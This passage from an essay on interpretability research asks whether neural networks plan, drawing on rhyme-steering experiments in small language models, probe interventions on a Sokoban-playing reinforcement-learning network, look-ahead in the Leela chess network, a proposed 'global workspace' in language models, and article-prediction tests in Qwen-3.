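In *Planning or Improvisation*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Haiku experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, he activated a feature for "around" at the newline before a poem's last line. Gemma 2 2B then started that line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, but the steering did not increase the number of lines ending with a new rhyme, excluding those that ended in "around" itself.

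He looked for features by checking which words they promoted, so he might have missed features that carry a plan. So he also replaced the whole state at the newline, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two states differed, so the newline carried some information about the earlier word, but that information had little or no effect on the rhyme. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test.

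Jacopin's steered lines also show that a model can correct its course without a plan. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme. The model still often reached that rhyme when he injected "around" without suppressing the features for the original rhyme. It did so in 164 of 720 lines, compared with 220 without steering.

In this respect, the small model resembles the cart that recalculates its course at every step. It can begin a line almost anywhere because it works out the rhyme near the end. Haiku is more like the pianist who prepares a fast passage in advance. By Frankfurt's standard, the small model provides better evidence of guidance, although Haiku provides better evidence of planning. To show which state sets the standard for the correction, a researcher would have to disturb the start of the second line and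 replace the state at the first line's last word in the same run, then check whether the second line ended in the new rhyme.

### Pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without any built-in way to simulate future moves. It processes the board three times before each move, and each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 grid.

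Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the numbers for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. If neither would happen, the correct answer was "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

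They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route.

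| Layer changed | Player's route: probe direction | Player's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random directions varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite well. The contrast is clearest for the box's route in the third layer, where random directions almost never succeeded. The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

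The researchers added the "never" direction again at every step, so we don't know whether the network would have kept to the long route after a single change. They also added the directions at the length set by the probes' training, which may have pushed the network's states outside their usual range. But in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the long route, including squares they had not altered, which would be unlikely if they had merely damaged its states.

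This is close to the experiment Pavese's account suggests, in which a researcher replaces one step of a plan and the other steps adapt. The plan also consists of moves and pushes the network can carry out, which practical representation requires.

Sokoban provides the most direct evidence of correction. In five examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall that blocked a planned route after the first step, and each time the network formed a new route around it. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the network switched to it in three. The researchers suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. They chose these ten examples as illustrations, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the network corrects its plans.

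The network's input includes the new wall, so the network may simply have produced a new plan for the changed board. That still counts as correction, since Frankfurt's coasting driver would also have to see an obstacle before steering around it.

The network also revises plans when nothing on the board has changed. In one level, its first plan was to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its path to another box. Within a few rounds of processing, it replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before acting, the plans they decoded became steadily more accurate.

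This resembles the responsible control that Löwenstein requires, because the network abandons plans that would fail. But the researchers did not look for a state that marks a route as bad and then change that state. Perhaps no such state exists, and the representation of the better route became stronger than that of the other, in which case the network would improve its plans without assessing them.

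### Looking ahead in chess

Most chess programs search through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Leela Chess Zero combines such a search with a neural network, which takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability without playing out any moves. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that this allows researchers to examine the activations for one square, and to replace activations with those from an altered position.

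In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues reported correlational and causal evidence that the network looks ahead. In many tactically complex positions, information about later moves seems to be important to its choice of the first move.

This result is narrower than the Sokoban one. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also chose unusually complex positions, where looking ahead is most useful. In ordinary positions, the network may rely more on simple rules of thumb.

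*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, the network could represent a winning sequence and still play another move, much as a language model's preference for the letter A can outweigh its belief about its opponent. So evidence that a network looks ahead in some positions doesn't show that look-ahead decides its move in others.

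### One state for many tasks

A plan is more useful if many processes can draw on it. Some neuroscientists think the brain has a "global workspace", which makes a small part of its information available for speech, reasoning and other uses, while most processing stays automatic. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that language models have something similar.

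They found it with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026), the lens measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that a given state makes the model ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call these representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on the work, places the J-space within a band of intermediate layers.

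One representation can serve many tasks, which is the finding most relevant to whether representations guide behaviour. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped the model from using the J-space, it could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost the ability to do more demanding tasks.

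The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so it is no surprise that changing them affects the output. The finding that one representation helps with several different questions is more informative, because the method does not guarantee it. The effect of removing the J-space is harder to interpret, since almost any damage is likely to disrupt difficult tasks before easy ones. It supports the workspace view only if removing an equally large part of the state elsewhere does less harm to the difficult tasks.

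A representation of France meets the condition of adjusting to the situation, because it leads to "Paris" after one question and "the euro" after another. It is therefore much more like a piece of knowledge than unit h1 is, since h1 always has the same effect. But the representation doesn't specify an outcome for the model to reach, so it can't serve as a standard for correcting mistakes. The finding shows how a state could be available to guide many kinds of behaviour, but not that it directs any of them towards a goal.

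### Are these just associations?

A sceptic may reply that none of these networks plans or aims at anything, and that they have only learned many associations in training, some of which happen to concern later words or moves. On this view, "rabbit" makes "like a" more likely, just as "salt" makes "pepper" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for a simple form of planning in Qwen-3 models. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article. Setting features for the upcoming noun to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Multiplying random features did not help.

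These effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features. The features for "accountant" therefore work partly through others, such as those that prepare the model to output "a" or "an". If "accountant" were directly associated with "an", the effects should have remained, so the result rules out a single direct association, but not a chain of two or three associations.

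The interventions also made almost no difference when the right article was "a". The models use "a" by default, so the features for the upcoming noun matter mainly when the default is wrong.

In Jacopin's experiment, activating the feature for "around" made the model say "around" immediately, as we would expect if the feature simply made the word more likely. When Lindsey and colleagues activated "green" in Haiku, the model wrote a line of poetry that led up to the word and ended with it. An association between "green" and "meadow" could explain some of the words leading up to "green", but not why "green" came last in a line about a helpful bot.

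The sceptic could add another association, between the end of a line and whichever word is already active, but each addition makes the proposal look more like a description of how the model plans. The same problem arises with the Sokoban network, which seems to build its routes by extending them a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Each extension could come from a simple learned association between neighbouring squares, but repeating it from both ends is a way of searching for a route, which computer scientists call bidirectional search.

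The evidence from Sokoban counts against a more interesting version of the sceptical view, that the network has memorised whole sequences of moves. The network learned on levels with four boxes, but it also formed workable plans in examples with five or six. It also planned routes when Bush and colleagues removed the player, leaving nobody to push the boxes, although it sometimes lost these plans after a while.

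When small models write rhymes, however, the sceptic seems to be right that there is no plan at the newline. Like the idle copy h3, the information a probe reads there does not affect the rhyme.

Language models also seem to plan in some tasks but not others. Qwen-3 14B prepares for "accountant" by choosing "an", but rarely prepares for a rhyme several words away. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan for a task only when this improves their predictions enough to be worthwhile. In ordinary training, a language model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct preceding words. Even if it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant", so learning to prepare helps it less.

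Hanna and Ameisen think that models may face more pressure to plan if they learn from the results of their own outputs, because they must deal with the consequences of their mistakes. The Sokoban network learned this way. But Sokoban is also unusually well suited to planning, since a single wrong push can make a level impossible and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search.
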